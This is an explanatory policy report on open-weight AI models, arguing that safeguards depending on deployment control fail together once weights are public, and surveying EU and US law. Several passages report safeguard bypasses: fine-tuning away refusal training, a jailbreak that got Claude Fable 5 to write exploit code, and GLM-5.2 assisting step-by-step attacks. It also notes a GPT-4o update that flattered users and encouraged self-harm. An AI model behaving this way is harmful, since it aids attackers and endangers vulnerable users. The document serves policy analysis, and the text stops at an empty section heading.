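# Open-weight AI models and the rules that depend on controlling deployment

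## Model weights, and who stands between a model and its users

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and whoever holds them can run the model and change it. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls, and people reach it only through a service such as ChatGPT.

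The distinction matters for law and policy because many protections against serious misuse of AI, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, work through that service. The company that runs it can test a model before customers get it, refuse customers, monitor what they do and cut them off. The company is also an obvious target for a lawsuit, but a person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without any such company.

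### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A modern language model is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeated correction, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the mistakes the model makes on examples. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network learns patterns in the data.

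Training produces a file of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, had about 1.5 billion of them, or about six gigabytes at four bytes each. Current models can be far larger, but they are still files that cost almost nothing to copy. Developing a leading system from scratch, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

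Inference is the technical name for running a trained model. The user's text goes in as numbers, the computer combines them with the weights layer by layer, and the model produces its answer a piece at a time. Ordinary inference leaves the weights as they were. Fine-tuning changes them: it is a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples, which might teach a general model to draft contracts or take medical notes. Developers also use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and somebody else can use it to unteach the refusals. It need not take much data. Some researchers, Bengio and colleagues report, have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model had generated. (Training one model on the outputs of another in this way is called distillation.)

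### One request, two routes

A user who asks for help finding security holes in web-server software may maintain the software or plan to break into it, and the same answer would be useful in either case.

To use a closed model, the user first opens an account, gives payment details and accepts the developer's terms. The user's program then sends a request to the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software use the model. A filter may screen the request. The weights are stored on the developer's server, and inference happens there. The model answers or refuses according to its training, and another filter may check the answer before it is sent. The developer can log the exchange, compare it with others from the same account, and close the account if the pattern suggests misuse.

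The developer can also change the model for everyone at once. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

To run a downloaded copy, a user gets the weights from a public site such as Hugging Face, the main repository for such models, and loads them onto their own computer or a rented server. That machine receives the request, runs inference and returns the answer. The model may still refuse, since refusal training is in the weights, but no developer sees the request, and no filter runs unless the user leaves one switched on. A user who dislikes the refusal can fine-tune it away, or look for a copy from which someone else has already removed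 it. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with serious harm.

The deployment gate is the point where a developer or host decides who may use a model and on what terms. Users have to go through this gate to reach a closed model, but not to run a copy they have downloaded.

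Many people who use open-weight models never download them, because the strongest ones need powerful hardware and it is easier to pay a company to host them. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that runs on a single server scores about ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scores about twenty-three points below. The same report found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight. A hosting company controls access only for its own customers, and anyone it turns away can try another host or rent a server and run the weights there.

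### What changes when the weights are public

Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access between a model kept entirely inside the company and one that is fully public. A developer may offer the model only inside an app, through an API, or through an API that also allows fine-tuning on the developer's own servers. The next levels are publishing the weights, publishing the weights with data and code under a restrictive licence, and publishing everything without restrictions. Once the weights can be downloaded, the developer no longer controls deployment. Publishing the data and code as well is very useful for science but adds very little to what users can do without being stopped.

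"Open-weight" and "open-source" are worth keeping apart because open source, in the software tradition, means that others can inspect, rebuild and redistribute the whole thing. Most AI releases described as open source fall short of that. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative and found that none came with the required account of its training data. Some full releases do exist, such as a national model that a Swiss public consortium published with its weights, data and training code.

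Licences vary too, and some forbid particular uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms stop anyone determined to ignore them. They cite reports that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight Llama models, although the licence expressly prohibited military use.

Much of the value of open weights also comes from nobody controlling access to them. People who could never afford to train a leading model can start from somebody else's and customise it for a minority language or a narrow trade. They can run it locally, which keeps patient records or client files off other companies' servers and works without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone. Casper and colleagues note that after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model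 in January 2025, independent groups could run safety research on a near-frontier model without asking for permission.

The drawbacks of open weights are that developers can't recall a model or see how people use it. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. Casper and colleagues found that people were downloading that model more than three million times a month. Repositories can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. And since no one sees the traffic, nobody knows with much confidence how many people use a given open-weight model, or for what, which makes it harder to weigh the benefits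 against the harms.

### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the strongest open-weight model at the beginning of December 2026. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, when the model matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model was Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on 1 December. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

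Other established families include DeepSeek's models, the GLM series from the Chinese company Zhipu (GLM-5.3 is its best-known recent member), Alibaba's Qwen, and Nvidia's Nemotron. Chinese developers produce the majority of Hugging Face's most popular models, and users have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen alone. Both findings come from Hugging Face's autumn survey, as reported in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

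The best models overall remain closed, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November. But some companies have both open and closed models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's new flagship, Qwen4-Max, among the models that customers can use only through an API, and OpenAI has published open weights while keeping its main products closed.

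### How the rules came to sit at the gate

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained in four sizes, but released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). It worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI spread the releases over nine months to study each size before releasing the next, and to let everyone else get used to machine-written text. Four outside research groups examined the model under legal agreements or through a controlled interface. OpenAI also watched public forums and found people discussing misuse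 but little sign of anyone doing it, though it acknowledged that state-backed groups would be harder to observe.

Staged release of this kind delays access to a model, but no one can recall a version once it is out, and the delay may end sooner than planned. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version. One student decided not to publish his copy, but another group published theirs. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that withholding the weights would not stop motivated people once the method was public. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

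In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes OpenAI as writing that this felt "inherently safer" than publishing a model whose access it could not later adjust. OpenAI also promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam. But the first reason its announcement gave for choosing an API was that selling the technology helps pay for the research.

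Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, generalized this practice. Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them the model itself. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls, which would otherwise have little effect. In Shevlane's view, GPT-2 does not qualify, because OpenAI only chose which information to disclose, and anyone who had a released version could modify it.

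Shevlane argues that choosing what to disclose can't separate good uses from bad, because no amount of know-how lets a user reach only the good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found a substitute for the missing code could use the model without restriction, while the rest couldn't use it at all. With GPT-3, by contrast, OpenAI could decide which applications to allow, ban or judge case by case, and enforce those decisions by monitoring traffic. Shevlane also considered building controls into copies that run on the user's own hardware, through licence keys or models that resist fine-tuning, but thought it "an uphill struggle".

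The obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to a few companies with commercial interests. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others do. If the public is to have a say, he thinks, governments or independent bodies should set the terms on which developers grant access. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes developers' control over access more important, because public rules would then take effect through it.

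Some developers now screen customers as well as uses. TecAdmin reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that Anthropic sells it mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes.

Five instruments make up most of the machinery around hosted models:

- In pre-deployment testing, the developer or an outside evaluator probes a model for dangerous abilities before customers get it, so that the developer can add safeguards or hold it back.
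- A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the model, on pain of losing access.
- API monitoring is the developer's watch over live traffic for signs of misuse.
- Cloud customer checks require companies that rent out computing power or hosted models to establish who their customers are, much as banks must.
- Developer liability makes the company that built a model pay for certain harms that result from it.

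A rule is gate-dependent if it works only while someone controls a model's deployment. Usage policies and API monitoring need a host. Testing and liability seem less dependent on one. A tester can examine a model before its release, and its publisher can still be identified afterward, but the test doesn't cover changes others make later, and Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be responsible for harm from a modified copy.

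Such rules share the assumption that someone controls access to the model. In assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research institute, an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. Planners list the assumptions, including unwritten ones, and ask which of them plausible events could break within the period the plan covers. A theft or leak could end the developer's control over access to a closed model, as happened with Stable Diffusion, while the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control deliberately on the day of release.

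## Why five kinds of rule fail together when weights are published

Once a model's weights are published, the rules around it still exist, but there may no longer be anybody in a position to apply them to a particular copy. The usage policy is still on the developer's website, and a court can still hear a lawsuit. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reviewed an existing set of risk protocols, concluded that many assume a developer who can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and adapted those for open release. Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM models and has an interest in publishing weights.

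### The five instruments, one at a time

Pre-deployment testing is the kind of rule that publication weakens least, because the developer, or an evaluator it lets in, can still test an open model before anyone else has it. But if testers miss something, the developer of a hosted model can add a filter the following week, while the developer of an open-weight model has only one chance to catch the problem. That developer also has to consider how others might modify the model. Testers can fine-tune it to see what it does without its refusals, but they can't try everything that strangers will. Tse and colleagues note that even well-meant fine-tuning on ordinary data can erode a model's refusals, so the model in use may differ from the one tested without anyone intending it. Because no later control can make up for a mistake, they recommend a wider safety margin for open releases, so that a test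 result counts as a warning at a lower level of ability.

A usage policy works only if somebody can refuse service to people who break it, and nobody can do that to someone running a private copy. The nearest substitute is the licence, which a developer could enforce in court if it learned of the breach and could find the person responsible. Some licences, however, restrict very little. Z.ai published its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 under the standard MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and the model's page, Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, advertises "no regional limits". Companies that host such a model can still impose their own terms on their customers.

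API monitoring depends on seeing the traffic, so a developer can't monitor copies of its model that people run elsewhere. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its own customers as closely as OpenAI monitors the users of a closed one. But if a user spreads requests over several hosts, or runs only the suspicious ones at home, each host sees only some of the requests, and those may look innocent.

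Cloud customer checks don't need the developer's cooperation. The company renting out servers or hosted models does the checking, and it must control hardware that the customer can't do without. Once the weights are published, customers don't need any particular supplier, and how much of the check remains depends largely on the model's size. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). That is far too large for an ordinary desktop computer, so most people who want to run the full model have to rent machines. The supplier then knows who is paying, though not necessarily which model is running or what the customer asks it. If a model fits on a laptop, there may be no supplier to do the checking.

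Developer liability looks the most independent of the five because a court doesn't need access to the model, but the court does need a defendant. A developer within its jurisdiction is easy to name. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) mentions that Florida has sued OpenAI over what the state calls a defective product. The person who misused a downloaded copy may be impossible to identify, and the person who removed the model's refusals may be known only by a username.

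The claimant must then prove causation. If a company hosts the model, its logs can show what someone asked and what the model answered. If the wrongdoer ran a private copy, any logs are on the wrongdoer's machine. The developer can also argue that several other models would have given the same help, so its release made no difference.

Later modification gives the developer another defence, since it trained the model to refuse and a stranger undid the training. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models as the result of many stages of modification and redistribution, often in different jurisdictions. Several people in several countries may each have contributed something to the harm. And a claimant who wins still has to collect. A judgment from an American court is worth little against a developer in another country that has no assets in the United States and whose courts won't enforce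 it. What survives publication is a lawsuit against a developer within reach, and the prospect of one may make that developer more careful before it publishes. (Who counts as responsible varies from statute to statute.)

Publication also ends recall and shutdown, because a developer can no longer withdraw a faulty version or switch a model off once others have downloaded it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against open release of the most capable systems, lists what a host can do after release, including limiting how fast customers send requests, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. A download ends each of these powers "with respect to that copy", but the developer can still patch or discontinue the version it hosts. Losing recall is a problem for honest users too. If many applications depend on a few open models, a flaw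 in one model will be present in every application built on it, and the fix will reach only those who install it.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers add backups because several safeguards are unlikely to fail at the same time. This approach is called defence in depth, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US nuclear regulator's call for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". Independence is harder to achieve than redundancy. Three backup generators in the same basement protect against a mechanical fault in one of them, but a single flood can disable all three. In 2011 the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan knocked out nearly all the emergency generators together. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure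 rates then gives far too low an estimate of the chance that they all fail.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, taken from Kapoor and colleagues, that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, greater customisability, local use, and the developer's inability to withdraw the model or to monitor it. All five follow from other people having the model file, so regulators do not face five separate problems that each need their own rule.

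Let c be the chance of the shared cause, which here means that a misuser has a capable enough model with nobody controlling access to it. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the rates at which the individual safeguards fail when the shared cause is absent. If the shared cause disables all of them, the chance that every safeguard fails is

P = c + (1 − c) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

The c at the start covers cases where the shared cause occurs and all the safeguards fail, and the rest covers cases where it doesn't occur but they all happen to fail.

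If each of the five instruments fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, c is zero and P is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. If c is 0.3, then P = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.00001, or about 0.3. The risk is some 30,000 times higher, although each instrument is as good as before. The numbers are illustrative, but P is roughly equal to c whenever c is much larger than the product of the failure rates.

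A legislator might add a sixth rule, such as a duty to watermark model output. Tse and colleagues explain that a host can embed watermarks as the model generates its output, but that a local copy runs without them, and that fine-tuning can remove marks built into the weights. This rule therefore depends on the gate too. If it also fails 10% of the time, P falls only from 0.300007 to 0.3000007. A safeguard that works whether or not anyone controls the model, such as faster repair of the software that attackers are targeting, would halve P to about 0.15 even if it failed half the time.

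*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same kind of arithmetic to alignment techniques, which are methods of making a model itself behave safely. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case out of ten billion if their failures were independent, and in one case out of ten if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique to a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the rest. That advice seems equally good for rules.

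For simplicity, the formula assumes that the safeguards fail independently as long as the gate holds. This is probably too optimistic, since a user skilled enough to fool a filter may also know how to avoid the monitoring team's attention. The formula also treats all five instruments as useless once the shared cause occurs. Testing and liability have some of their effect earlier, by persuading a developer to delay or withhold a dangerous model. That reduces c, which helps a great deal, but it has to happen before the weights are published.

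### How many misusers would switch

Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer has almost no control over how that copy is used. Misuse in general is still partly constrained, because other companies still control access to their own models, and many of their customers, including dishonest ones, will keep using those models.

Suppose the gates would stop a share g of misuse if everyone had to use a closed model, and a share s of misusers can switch to an open model and do so. The remaining misuse, as a fraction of what would happen with no gates at all, is

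(1 − s)(1 − g) + s

The people who don't switch make up 1 − s of the total, and the gate fails to stop a fraction 1 − g of what they attempt, while nothing stops the people who do switch. With g at 0.9, the remaining misuse is 0.10 if nobody can switch, 0.19 if a tenth of misusers can, and 0.55 if half can. This is the earlier equation with a share of people in place of the probability of an event.

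With remaining misuse at 0.55, the gates still prevent 45% of misuse, but improving them helps less. When half of misusers can switch, raising g from 0.9 to 0.99 would take an enormous effort and lower remaining misuse only to 0.505. Halving s from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower it to 0.325.

The formula counts everyone equally, so it doesn't show who switches. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the added risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. If so, s may be low overall but high among state-backed groups and organised criminals, who can do the most damage. But the open model may also be less effective for misuse. If each attempt with it did half as much harm, the remaining harm at s = 0.5 would be 0.05 + 0.25, or 0.30. People who disagree about whether open weights undermine closed-model rules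 are often disagreeing about these quantities, none of which is easy to measure.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The two were the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were off worldwide by the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping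 US Order* (2026).

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, called the order's use of export-control law unprecedented. The head of the Commerce bureau responsible later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none was required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

A report by Amazon researchers had alarmed the government. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. K2.7's predecessor, K2.6, was among the leading open-weight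 models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but if the company was right, the order withdrew an ability that people could easily get elsewhere.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed named "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small separate model that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. That figure covers one technique and isn't an estimate of g. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model was back online the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

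Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on Tuesday 16 June. By 17 June, Willison could choose from nine companies hosting it on OpenRouter. Zhipu's shares had risen 32.8% on Monday 15 June, Chang reports in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*.

One letter to one company was enough to withdraw a closed model worldwide. No letter could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 after 16 June, because even if the Commerce Department had written to Hugging Face or to American hosts, anyone with a copy would still have had it. Reddie points out that open-weight models have so far escaped American export restrictions because no one can practically contain them after publication.

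Anthropic, government teams and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the bypass still came to light within three days. Anthropic could fix it because every request went through its servers. Z.ai could not do the same for the copies of GLM-5.2 that other people were running.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), finished examining GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the weights came out. It downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, as any well-funded user could. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing a working attack step by step. CAISI added that people who host the model themselves can get around its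 refusals. These results are useful to defenders, but they came too late to affect the release.

Somebody who wanted the hacking abilities that worried the government would have found GLM-5.2 a considerable step down from the models Anthropic had switched off. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but put its cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a full attack when given known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. CAISI didn't test Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* compares GLM-5.2 with Fable 5 on office work. It gives ratings of 1,266 for GLM-5.2 and 1,587 for Fable 5 on a benchmark of spreadsheets, presentations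 and memos.

The order's role in causing the release is also doubtful. Graylin and Rosenwasser call GLM-5.2 the market's "reply" and deny that the timing was a coincidence. But Z.ai can't have trained a 753-billion-parameter model overnight, so the order influenced at most the date and the advertising. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described an opening for Chinese companies, as the shutdown raised doubts about the reliability of American AI services. That is evidence about ordinary customers, but the episode didn't measure the share s, which is about misusers.

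Abrupt cutoffs may still make it easier for misusers to switch to open-weight models. According to the National Law Review, French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies themselves. Governments that cut off access abruptly give honest customers a reason to switch. If enough of them do, more companies will host open-weight models and more people will know how to run them, which makes switching easier for everyone, including misusers.

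### Leaks and theft

After Stable Diffusion, Meta's new language model LLaMA also leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over file-sharing networks. Meta had checked each applicant, and its licence ruled out commercial use, but neither measure stopped people who followed the link. Meta asked websites to remove copies. In July it published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

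A leak isn't quite as bad as publication for the rules that depend on controlling deployment. Companies are free to host a model released under the MIT licence, but they risk being sued if they host leaked weights, so the large repositories and cloud providers probably wouldn't host them. People who wanted to misuse the model would have to find the weights and run them themselves, and fewer would manage it.

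Theft gives the weights to one party, who has good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer's gate still works for everybody else, and the developer may not know about the theft. Counted in people, s would be close to zero, but the thief might be a foreign intelligence service. File size is only a modest obstacle, since a model as large as GLM-5.2 would take less than three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection.

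The thief would also leave behind most of Fable 5's safeguards, because only its refusal training is in the weights. Anthropic's other safeguards were classifiers, monitoring for patterns of misuse and a rule that it keeps customer data for 30 days.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting abilities from its models by querying them systematically. The developer may notice, because the queries go through its own API. But if the laboratory then publishes the weights of the model it trained this way, anyone can download those abilities.

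## What current laws require of published models

The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, which apply whether a developer sells access or publishes the weights. Developers must meet most of the requirements by the day of release. After that, the original developer must still keep documents up to date and report serious incidents, but people who modify or run a copy have hardly any duties under these laws.

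### The EU's open-source exemption

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different kinds of task. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if it can produce language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model for download counts as placing it on the market, so a laboratory in Beijing can become a provider by posting weights where Europeans can get them.

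The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the AI Act's text as amended in July 2026, sets out four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two don't apply if the model has a free and open-source licence and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A provider outside the EU that meets these conditions also doesn't have to appoint a representative there.

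Developers lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use or collect personal data in return for access, unless the data serve only security purposes, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer that keeps a little control over its users through a paid licence therefore has more paperwork than one that gives up control entirely. The European Commission reasons that open models help research and that much about them is already public. That is a fair reason to waive documentation, though a completely transparent model can still be dangerous.

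The exemption therefore doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which in practice means those about as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models, even if they publish the weights, must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

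Some strong open models may still fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, the European Commission could designate it, but the three state laws give no one an equivalent power.

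### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

The AI Act gives little detail on how a provider should reduce systemic risk. Most of the detail is in the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

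The Code's safety and security chapter partly accounts for open release. Signatories commit to release a model only if it meets their criteria for acceptable risk. Their safeguards should withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, and the strength required depends partly on how the developer plans to distribute the model. This is demanding for an open-weight developer if taken seriously, since anyone can fine-tune its model with no time limit. But developers write their own criteria, and the Code doesn't specify how much tampering a model must withstand.

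Other commitments weaken or end with publication. Signatories must protect weights from theft only until they publish or delete them. A closed model is exempt from this commitment if some downloadable model is more capable, presumably because a thief would gain little. To find incidents, the Code suggests checking police reports, news and social media, and making it easy for users to report problems. An open-weight developer would have to rely mainly on these sources.

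The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that doesn't comply. A provider of open weights could do little to comply beyond deleting its official download page and closing its hosted service.

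### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes an open model and passes it on may become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that if the modifier can't find out that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The Commission expects very few modifiers to reach it.

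Those who become providers by modifying a model need to document only their changes and the new data they used. But if the model carries systemic risk, they take on all the duties for that class, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original developer and the modifier may both have obligations. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

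The EU's test for modified models measures the computing power used in the modification, which is a poor guide to danger. A hospital supplier might use a great deal of computing power to teach a model medical vocabulary, while somebody else removes the model's refusals in an afternoon. Only the supplier could plausibly come near the threshold. The rule makes sense as protection for the thousands of small firms that adapt open models, but it means the EU's model rules don't cover the modification most likely to lead to serious misuse.

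### Product liability and free software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injuries and some other losses caused by a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

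A volunteer who posts a model as a hobby is therefore safe from these claims. It is harder to judge the position of a company that gives away weights while selling a faster hosted version of the same model. The download is free, but it also advertises the paid service, and a court could well call that commercial. This question matters because most leading open-weight models come from companies that sell products or services.

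A business that builds free software into its own product is liable for defects in that software even when the original author isn't. A business also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it changes the product's purpose or risks, so cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could qualify.

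The Directive also eases some problems of proof. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink just because someone else's act contributed to the damage. Still, the claimant has to persuade the court that a model is defective when it gives harmful help to a person who asked for it. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect wasn't there when it released the product. Only individuals can claim, so a company that loses money in a cyberattack would have to sue under another law.

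### How California and New York gave up release bans

In 2024, California's legislature came close to regulating what other people might do with published weights. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down any model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. After open-source developers objected to broader wording, the sponsors limited this requirement to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded.

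The bill dealt with other copies by restricting release. A developer could not make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies and versions that other people had lightly fine-tuned. The developer of an open model would have had to predict what others could do with it and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. Critics thought this made developers responsible for what strangers did. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost without regard to how people would use them.

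New York's RAISE Act initially followed the same approach. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The original text, from the New York State Senate, required tests of whether somebody could increase the risk by modifying a model or using it to build another. But Hochul had already negotiated a replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement dropped both provisions and followed California's SB 53, a transparency law that Newsom signed in September 2025.

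### What the three state laws require

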